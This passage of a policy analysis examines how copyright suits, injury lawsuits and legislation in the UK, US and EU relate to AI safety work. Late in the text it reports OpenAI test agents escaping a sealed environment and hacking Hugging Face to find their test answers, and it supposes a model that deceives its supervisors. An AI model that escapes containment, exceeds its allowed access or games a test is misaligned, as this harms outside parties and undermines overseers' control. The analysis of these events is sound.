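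The government's stated objection has also changed. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that on the BBC in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law because it could cut the country off from the newest models. As in early 2025, the worry is how American developers would react.

Ministers have meanwhile sought some of the same powers by another route, proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause is close to the purpose of the original bill and doesn't depend on settling the copyright dispute. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's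 remark, unless he was thinking of a more general law. The copyright dispute may have held up the safety bill for some months in 2025, but fear of losing American investment and models explains more of the two-year delay since ministers first meant to publish it.

### Hollywood and California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate severe risks from AI. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness contributed to mass casualties or to at least $500 million of damage.

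The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the assembly passed an amended version in August by about three to one. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American actors and broadcasters, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. On 24 September more than 125 people from the entertainment industry did the same in an open letter, including the director J.J. Abrams and the actors Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill. They argued that the bill would protect everyone, not only artists. Newsom vetoed it five days later, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

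The entertainers' support went beyond their own interests. SAG-AFTRA had gone on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly to limit studios' use of digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's face or voice. On 17 September 2024, Newsom signed two bills on replicas at the union's headquarters. These gave the union the laws its members needed most, but it still wanted him to sign a bill about catastrophes.

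But copyright lawsuits did little to create this alliance. Actors rarely own the copyright in the films they appear in, and their main grievances were about jobs and likenesses. The open letter probably brought the bill more publicity than political power. It came after the legislature had voted, so it could influence only Newsom, and he was not persuaded.

The companies' positions on SB 1047 did not match their disputes with authors either. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Andrea Bartz and her co-plaintiffs sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024, and two days later the company wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

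Creators and safety campaigners have found it easier to unite against a particular company, since they only have to agree on what they want to stop. *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes opposition to OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business. Former employees worried about safety filed a brief against the plan, and the post also lists "creatives for copyright" among the opponents.

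### The attempts to ban state AI laws

After SB 1047, the industry and its supporters in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause threatened future safety laws like Wiener's as well as laws that musicians and actors had already won, such as Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, which was passed to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices.

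This gave creators a direct reason to oppose the ban, and SAG-AFTRA and the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of music and entertainment groups, both did. Their most useful ally was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, where the music industry is a large employer. She negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, that shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on people's names, images and voices, provided that the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

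Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying the clause could let technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole clause, and even Cruz voted for removal.

Senators had little reason to defend the ban once the deal had failed, so the vote overstates how much they cared about AI laws. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and many children's groups had also objected to the ban, alongside creators. Still, Blackburn's change of mind was the turning point, and Tennessee's musicians were one reason the ban worried her. This is the clearest case of creators helping to keep safety legislation possible. That September, California passed a milder successor to SB 1047 that it could hardly have enforced under the ban.

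The failed compromise also shows how the alliance could split. It would have protected performers' likenesses while still blocking most state laws on dangerous models. If its exemptions had been worded more firmly, the music industry might have accepted it and left the safety campaigners to oppose it alone.

Republican leaders in Congress considered reviving the ban in the annual defence bill but gave up in early December 2025. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws it considered burdensome. According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the White House also encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing and a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, while maintaining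 that training on copyrighted material is legal. A performer worried mainly about replicas could gain from such a package even if it overrode California's safety law.

Two days before the White House published those recommendations, Blackburn released a draft federal bill that combined the two causes. It would have declared that unlicensed training is not fair use, required frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, and replaced some state laws. Combining the causes could attract more supporters, or it could repeat Kyle's mistake, because a senator who objects to either half has a reason to block both.

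Developers and their opponents both have reasons to link copyright with AI regulation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI wants unrestricted access to copyrighted material* describes a 2025 proposal in which OpenAI asked the US government to endorse fair use and complained of "overly burdensome state laws". OpenAI argued that either copyright restrictions or state laws could help China overtake the United States. When a company seeks relief from both copyright claims and state regulation, the people who rely on those protections have an obvious reason to cooperate.

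### The European code's separate chapters

The European Union addressed copyright and safety separately. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in three chapters on 10 July 2025, describes how they can comply. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all such developers, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models could pose "systemic" risks, which in practice means frontier developers.

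The two chapters require quite different work. The copyright chapter requires a developer to respect websites' machine-readable refusals, avoid sites known for piracy, take steps to prevent infringing output and give copyright owners a way to complain. The safety chapter requires it to assess whether a model could escape human control or help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents.

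A company can sign some chapters and not others. By early August 2025 the large developers had made these choices:

| Developer | Copyright chapter | Safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Refused | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Refused |

Elon Musk's xAI said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions went too far. If the code had been a single document, xAI might well have rejected all of it, so splitting it into chapters probably gained the safety chapter one signatory. The split did not win over Meta, which rejected the safety chapter along with the rest, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act.

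Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence of safety work, because a signatory may do only what it would have done anyway. The AI Act still binds companies that refuse to sign all or part of the code. Meta must meet the Act's safety requirements, and xAI must show in some other way that it respects copyright. The Act gave the Commission the power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

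The Commission also separated the drafting, giving copyright and transparency to one working group of independent experts and severe risks to three others. Arguments about copyright therefore did not take up the time of the people writing the safety rules. But all the chapters came out together, more than two months after the code's May deadline, so a dispute over any one of them could have delayed the rest. The separation also gave creators no particular reason to defend the safety chapter. At the end of July, dozens of their organisations condemned the EU's measures, saying they did too little for copyright.

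The code, the British case and the two American fights suggest that how politicians combine copyright and AI safety matters more for safety rules than the copyright dispute itself. In Britain, a minister tied the two subjects together and the safety bill stalled, while the European Commission separated them and the safety rules came out alongside the copyright rules. In Washington, the ban's sponsors used a single clause that threatened both creators' laws and safety laws, which gave creators and safety advocates a reason to oppose it.

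Four cases are few, though, and each has another explanation. British ministers also feared losing American investment. The Commission was carrying out a law that already existed, which is easier than passing a new one. SB 1047 and the federal ban are hardly independent, since SAG-AFTRA and many of the same companies took part in both. No lawsuit clearly changed what legislators did about severe risks in any of the four cases, although the suits may have made creators angrier and better organised.

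### The US government's case for fair use

On 1 September 2026, three days before OpenAI and its opponents asked for summary judgment, the US government told Judge Stein that training on copyrighted text is fair use. The government is not a party to the case, but Sag explains that a federal statute lets it state its interests without the court's permission. Sag broadly agrees with the filing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out in a note to clients, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, that the government has turned a policy debate into a position in a lawsuit.

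The US Department of Justice's legal argument separates training from output. It accepts that a model may infringe when it reproduces an article for a user, but argues that this does not affect whether copying the article for training was fair. It mentions that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. Nobody thinks she owed Hemingway money for every book she later published. The comparison is less helpful on scale, because Didion, unlike a model, could not write millions of books a year.

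The rest of the argument is about national interests. The US Constitution gives Congress power over copyright to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and the department argues that limiting the development of language models would obstruct that progress and hinder "American prosperity and economic mobility". It cites OpenAI's own account of a model disproving a conjecture in geometry, and Anthropic's account of Claude's work on protein design, as evidence of scientific breakthroughs. It also repeats the warning that only the largest companies could afford licences, and adds that the fees would mostly subsidise old media companies.

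The department makes more cautious claims about the harm from licensing than some of the industry's defenders do. It says mandatory licences would "at least hamper innovation" and help competitors in countries that ignore US copyright, but it takes no position on whether licensing is feasible and does not claim that a ruling against OpenAI would destroy the American industry.

The department hardly mentions danger from AI in its 20-page filing. It quotes a June 2026 executive order saying that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and concludes from this that the country must rapidly deploy the best and most secure technology. On this view, slower development is itself the threat because it would give foreign adversaries an advantage. Campaigners who want lawsuits to slow the companies down see that delay as the main benefit of the lawsuits.

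Even if Stein rules against OpenAI, the filing could influence what happens to the company's models. The department argues that any remedy should go no further than the plaintiffs' own injury requires, and that a "tiny sliver" of copied outputs could not justify cutting off a model's other uses. If Stein accepted that argument, it would be harder for the Times to have a GPT model destroyed.

### The outside briefs

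Stein admitted 56 friend-of-the-court briefs on 6 November 2026. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither side. Kang thinks the total is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court.

The sides do not divide neatly into artists and technologists. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) lists a group of AI start-ups among the plaintiffs' supporters. Library associations and the Authors Alliance, a group for writers who favour wide access to their work, supported OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position. According to Rijo, it accepts that training was probably fair but argues that ChatGPT's fetching of web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably is not. OpenAI published excerpts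 from 20 of the supportive filings on its website under the title "Fair use benefits everyone" and included none from the other side.

No argument about severe AI risk stands out among the briefs. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that filed for OpenAI, sorted them all into five issues: transformativeness, market harm, good faith, piracy and the market for licences. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, built its brief around licensing, lost markets and OpenAI's use of pirated books. On the defendants' side, CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), a summary by a technology trade association, argues that copyright exists to promote progress, not to protect established businesses from competition.

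An index of this kind could miss a paragraph about weapons or loss of control in a brief on another subject. Such a paragraph is most likely to appear in the brief from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which in 2023 asked US regulators to stop OpenAI from releasing new models, partly for public safety reasons. Hendrix reports that the Center filed in support of neither side. None of the filers he names is an organisation devoted mainly to preventing severe harm from AI.

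At least 44 of the 56 briefs discuss "market dilution", Judge Chhabria's suggestion that AI-written books could flood the market for human ones. The unions' brief quotes an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make "genre fiction authors" worry about being replaced on Amazon. EFF replies that if readers prefer AI-assisted romances to Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton*, copyright law gives her no right to stop them. There is less evidence that AI books displace human ones than the volume of argument suggests. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*, notes that in October Judge Stein struck out a study suggesting such displacement, after OpenAI accused the study's author of failing to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The study's author denies having one.

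In 2024, SAG-AFTRA asked Governor Newsom to sign a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. In 2026, it joined the Writers Guilds in signing the unions' brief, which asked Judge Stein to protect their members' livelihoods. This doesn't necessarily mean the union changed its mind about severe risk, because a governor can consider any danger to the public, while a judge deciding fair use has to connect each argument to the four factors. The danger of an AI-assisted pandemic would fit copyright even worse than market dilution, which Sag argues already fits badly because copyright gives rights to individuals and dilution is a speculative harm to authors as a group.

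The government's argument relies on a Supreme Court ruling that lets judges consider the public benefits of copying under the fourth factor. If cures and scientific discoveries count in favour of training, a plaintiff could argue that help with weapons should count against it. But the judge would probably ask how much of that danger came from copying the plaintiff's work, and the New York Times would have great difficulty showing that training on its articles had enabled a model to help someone make a nerve agent.

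## Comparison with lawsuits about injury

Injury lawsuits often require a judge to consider whether a model is dangerous, a question with little bearing on fair use. Since 2024, families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children, and American states have sued over risks to the public. If developers mainly change the conduct that a lawsuit targets, these cases should have led to protective measures that the copyright suits did not.

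### Garcia v. Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders, and Google, which had hired the founders. Tech Justice Law, which represents her, describes the case on its page *Ensuring AI Safety* as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company.

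Garcia argued that Character.AI was a defective product and that its makers were negligent and failed to warn users. The defendants replied that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

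Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests to release GPT-4o ahead of a rival. In November, OpenAI denied causing the death, saying that Adam had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. That month, two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of teenagers and adults. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the new suits also alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings.

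Both companies changed their products soon after the first families sued.

| Lawsuit | Change | Date | Time since filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia, 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors and a reminder after an hour's use | 22 October 2024 | Same day |
| | Announces a separate model for teenagers | 12 December 2024 | 7 weeks |
| | Starts weekly activity reports for parents | 25 March 2025 | 5 months |
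| | Announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | 29 October 2025 | 12 months |
| Raine, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 5 weeks |
| | Reports better answers to users in crisis, after training with clinicians' help | 27 October 2025 | 2 months |
| | Begins estimating users' ages, to apply stricter settings to minors | 20 January 2026 | 5 months |

Character.AI must have begun designing its first measures before the day Garcia sued, probably after Sewell's death or after learning that a suit and press coverage were coming. Three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI had already announced break reminders and work on detecting distress.

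### Regulators and the press

The companies also faced pressure outside the courts. The day before the Raines sued, 45 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies about the risks to children (Werner, 2025, *California AG to AI Industry*). On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots and children. Five days later, Garcia and Adam's father testified before a Senate committee. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and regulators' questions.

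OpenAI also had a reason to listen to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because it needed them to accept its plan to become a more conventional business. AP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that the two officials told OpenAI on 5 September that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety. Later that month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

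The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on conditions that included a safety committee on OpenAI's board with the power to stop the release of a model. That is much closer to safety work than parental controls are. OpenAI agreed to it without a court order because the officials could block a deal worth billions.

The effects of the suits are hard to separate from those of the other pressures, because the Raines quoted their son's conversations in their complaint and reporters and senators then repeated them. The suits probably made the companies act sooner and more visibly. But the dates don't show that a family suing without the publicity, or regulators acting without the families' evidence, would have achieved the same.

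### Why most of these changes are user protection

Parental controls let a parent limit when a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive alerts about signs of acute distress. They don't help OpenAI test its models for dangerous abilities. Age estimates do little to stop terrorists, who are likely to be adults. Character.AI isn't a frontier developer, so its changes are weak evidence about efforts to prevent severe harm.

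The allegation about GPT-4o's early release is more relevant to safety work. If a jury held OpenAI liable for rushing its tests, the company would have a reason to allow more time before each release, and the staff who test for weapons knowledge could use that time too. But OpenAI could also respond to the verdict by adding tests for suicidal conversations without changing the rest of its schedule.

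Like copyright suits, injury suits could also crowd out safety work by taking up executives' time. Bonta said that OpenAI had put "some of their top people in a room with us" to discuss children's use of chatbots.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) opens with OpenAI's advertising for its parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." Uthmeier thus used the controls, which OpenAI had introduced within weeks of the Raines' suit, as evidence that the company was misleading parents. A developer could conclude that it should make its product safer, or that it should make fewer public statements about safety.

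Uthmeier argues that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and that Altman is personally liable. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation among the ten counts. The complaint cites Adam Raine's death and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit, describes the remedies in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Most would protect users, such as limits on collecting children's data.

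In September a federal judge sent the case back to the state court where Uthmeier had filed it (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT. He argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for such limits and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The motion appears to be still pending. If it were granted, a case that began as consumer protection would restrict frontier development more than any copyright ruling has.

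### Suits about misuse and models that broke out

Some plaintiffs have sued over harm that a ChatGPT user did, or might do, to other people. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, days after the man's former girlfriend sued (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company could have prevented it by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. If this suit succeeds, it could affect safety work, because a system that finds users planning a shooting might also find users planning a biological attack.

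Uthmeier's motion also cites a type of incident that had not happened when the Raines sued. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Copies of the model, working as autonomous agents, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that the agents reasoned Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

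On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part, and that OpenAI had run the tests without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking. OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July.

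LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It relies on a state rule, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. To show an injury of its own, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public. It seeks a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

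California sued on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and wants the court to impose penalties and make the company change its practices. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information. He counts 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has found. Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar attacks by their own models.

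Containing a model during tests is safety work, so these suits target such work directly. There is little sign yet that they have changed it, because OpenAI had responded to the attack before anyone sued over it. On 4 August a group of states wrote to the company (Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that they demanded a halt to the kind of testing that had led to the attack. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, five weeks before LASST sued. In its reply to California's suit, quoted in Farrell's *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (2026), the company described its efforts as dating from the incident.

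### Why tort law has trouble with catastrophe

Tort law makes people who wrongfully injure others pay compensation. The prospect of paying should make a company careful, but this deterrent works poorly for a catastrophe. Nobody can claim compensation for a pandemic that hasn't happened, and afterwards there may be few courts or plaintiffs left. Even if enough remained, no company could pay for all the damage. OpenAI, which Florida's complaint values at more than $850 billion, could cover less than a tenth of $10 trillion in damage.

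The economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect on a company's precautions in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In a simple version of his model, a company chooses how much to spend on precautions, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending x rises, H is the harm, and A is what the company owns. If H is larger than A, the company plans as though the harm were only A. A developer with $200 billion therefore plans for a $10 trillion catastrophe as though it would do only $200 billion of harm, one-fiftieth of the real amount.

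A state that sues for an injunction avoids part of this problem. Bonta and Uthmeier can ask a judge to stop a dangerous practice without waiting for a catastrophe or putting a dollar value on it. But the judge then has to decide what counts as an adequate test environment, and the developer knows far more about that than the court does.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, which are sums beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was risking a much larger one. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement. He would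 also hold developers of dangerous systems liable without proof of carelessness, as courts do with companies that use explosives.

Suppose a developer with $200 billion is about to release a model that tends to deceive its supervisors. The release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs somebody $50 million. The expected harm is $1 billion from the catastrophe and $5 million from the accident.

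Under ordinary rules the developer expects to pay much less, about $25 million. Of this, $20 million comes from the chance of losing everything in a catastrophe, and $5 million is expected compensation for the accident. If a $300 million testing programme would find and remove the tendency, society would gain overall, but the developer would save only $25 million and so has no financial reason to run it.

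The gap is the $980 million of expected catastrophic harm that the developer would never pay for. Since the smaller accident has a 1 in 10 chance, the court should add ten times the gap, or $9.8 billion, to the damages for that accident. The developer's expected bill then rises to $1,005 million, which equals the expected harm, so the testing programme becomes worth its cost.

The calculation depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. If the jury thinks the chance of catastrophe is different, the award changes in proportion:

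| Jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Punitive damages |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.98 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $9.8 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $98 billion |

Experts on AI disagree by more than this, so two juries hearing the same facts could reach awards that differ by a factor of a hundred. Weil's defenders can answer that ordinary law also sets a number, which is close to zero.

The US Constitution is probably a harder obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the actual loss would be lawful. An award of $450 million, nine times the $50 million loss, would raise the developer's expected bill to only $70 million, still far less than the cost of the tests. In 1993 the Court had upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may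 not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, who would be nearly all the victims of a catastrophe.

Weil's method also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If the accident in the example had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening instead of 1 in 10, the award would have to be $980 billion, more than the developer owns. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce no accident to sue over. Developers might also concentrate on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect the underlying danger. Weil would therefore reserve the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

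A developer that could owe billions for a small accident would have a strong reason to hide it. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders learned a good deal from its report. Under Weil's rule, its lawyers might have urged it to settle quietly with Hugging Face.

That attack is close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind, but the victim, Hugging Face, didn't sue. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, called the company "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were "structural reasons" for its inaction, but didn't specify them in the published remarks. As the law stands, a company has little to gain from suing an important developer over a modest loss. The chance of a multi-billion-dollar award might have persuaded Hugging Face to sue.

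### Countable works and contested causes

Copyright owners, unlike injured people, can claim damages without proving that they were harmed. The Bartz plaintiffs could multiply the number of works on their list by a sum fixed in law, even if no author had lost a sale. The Raines have to show that ChatGPT caused their son's death, and OpenAI can argue that other things in his life caused it. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the legal link between the death and anyone else's earlier wrongdoing, although they recognise exceptions.

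These differences also make it hard to combine injury claims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. But most of them will never be able to show that ChatGPT harmed them, and a judge could hardly decide that question for all of them at once. If juries awarded $20 million per death, 75 families would have to win before OpenAI owed as much as Anthropic paid in Bartz.

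Penalties are easier to count in lawsuits brought by states. Florida's consumer law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* on OpenClassActions, a site that tracks lawsuits. At the maximum penalty, 150,000 violations would equal the Bartz settlement. Uthmeier says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, so a court that treated each misled user as a separate violation could impose a far larger sum. If the court instead counted one violation per advertisement, the total could be very small.

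However, the size of the threat doesn't explain how the companies responded. OpenAI launched parental controls five weeks after the Raines sued, although no court had put a value on their claim. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case, and no public evidence shows that its testing for dangerous capabilities changed as a result. The Raines complained about a product that OpenAI was still selling and could change cheaply, whereas the Bartz plaintiffs complained about past downloads.

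A developer can also change how it tests its models. If Bonta wins penalties for each future escape, OpenAI could owe less by building better test environments and watching its agents more closely. The penalties would give it the kind of financial reason to do safety work that copyright law has never provided.
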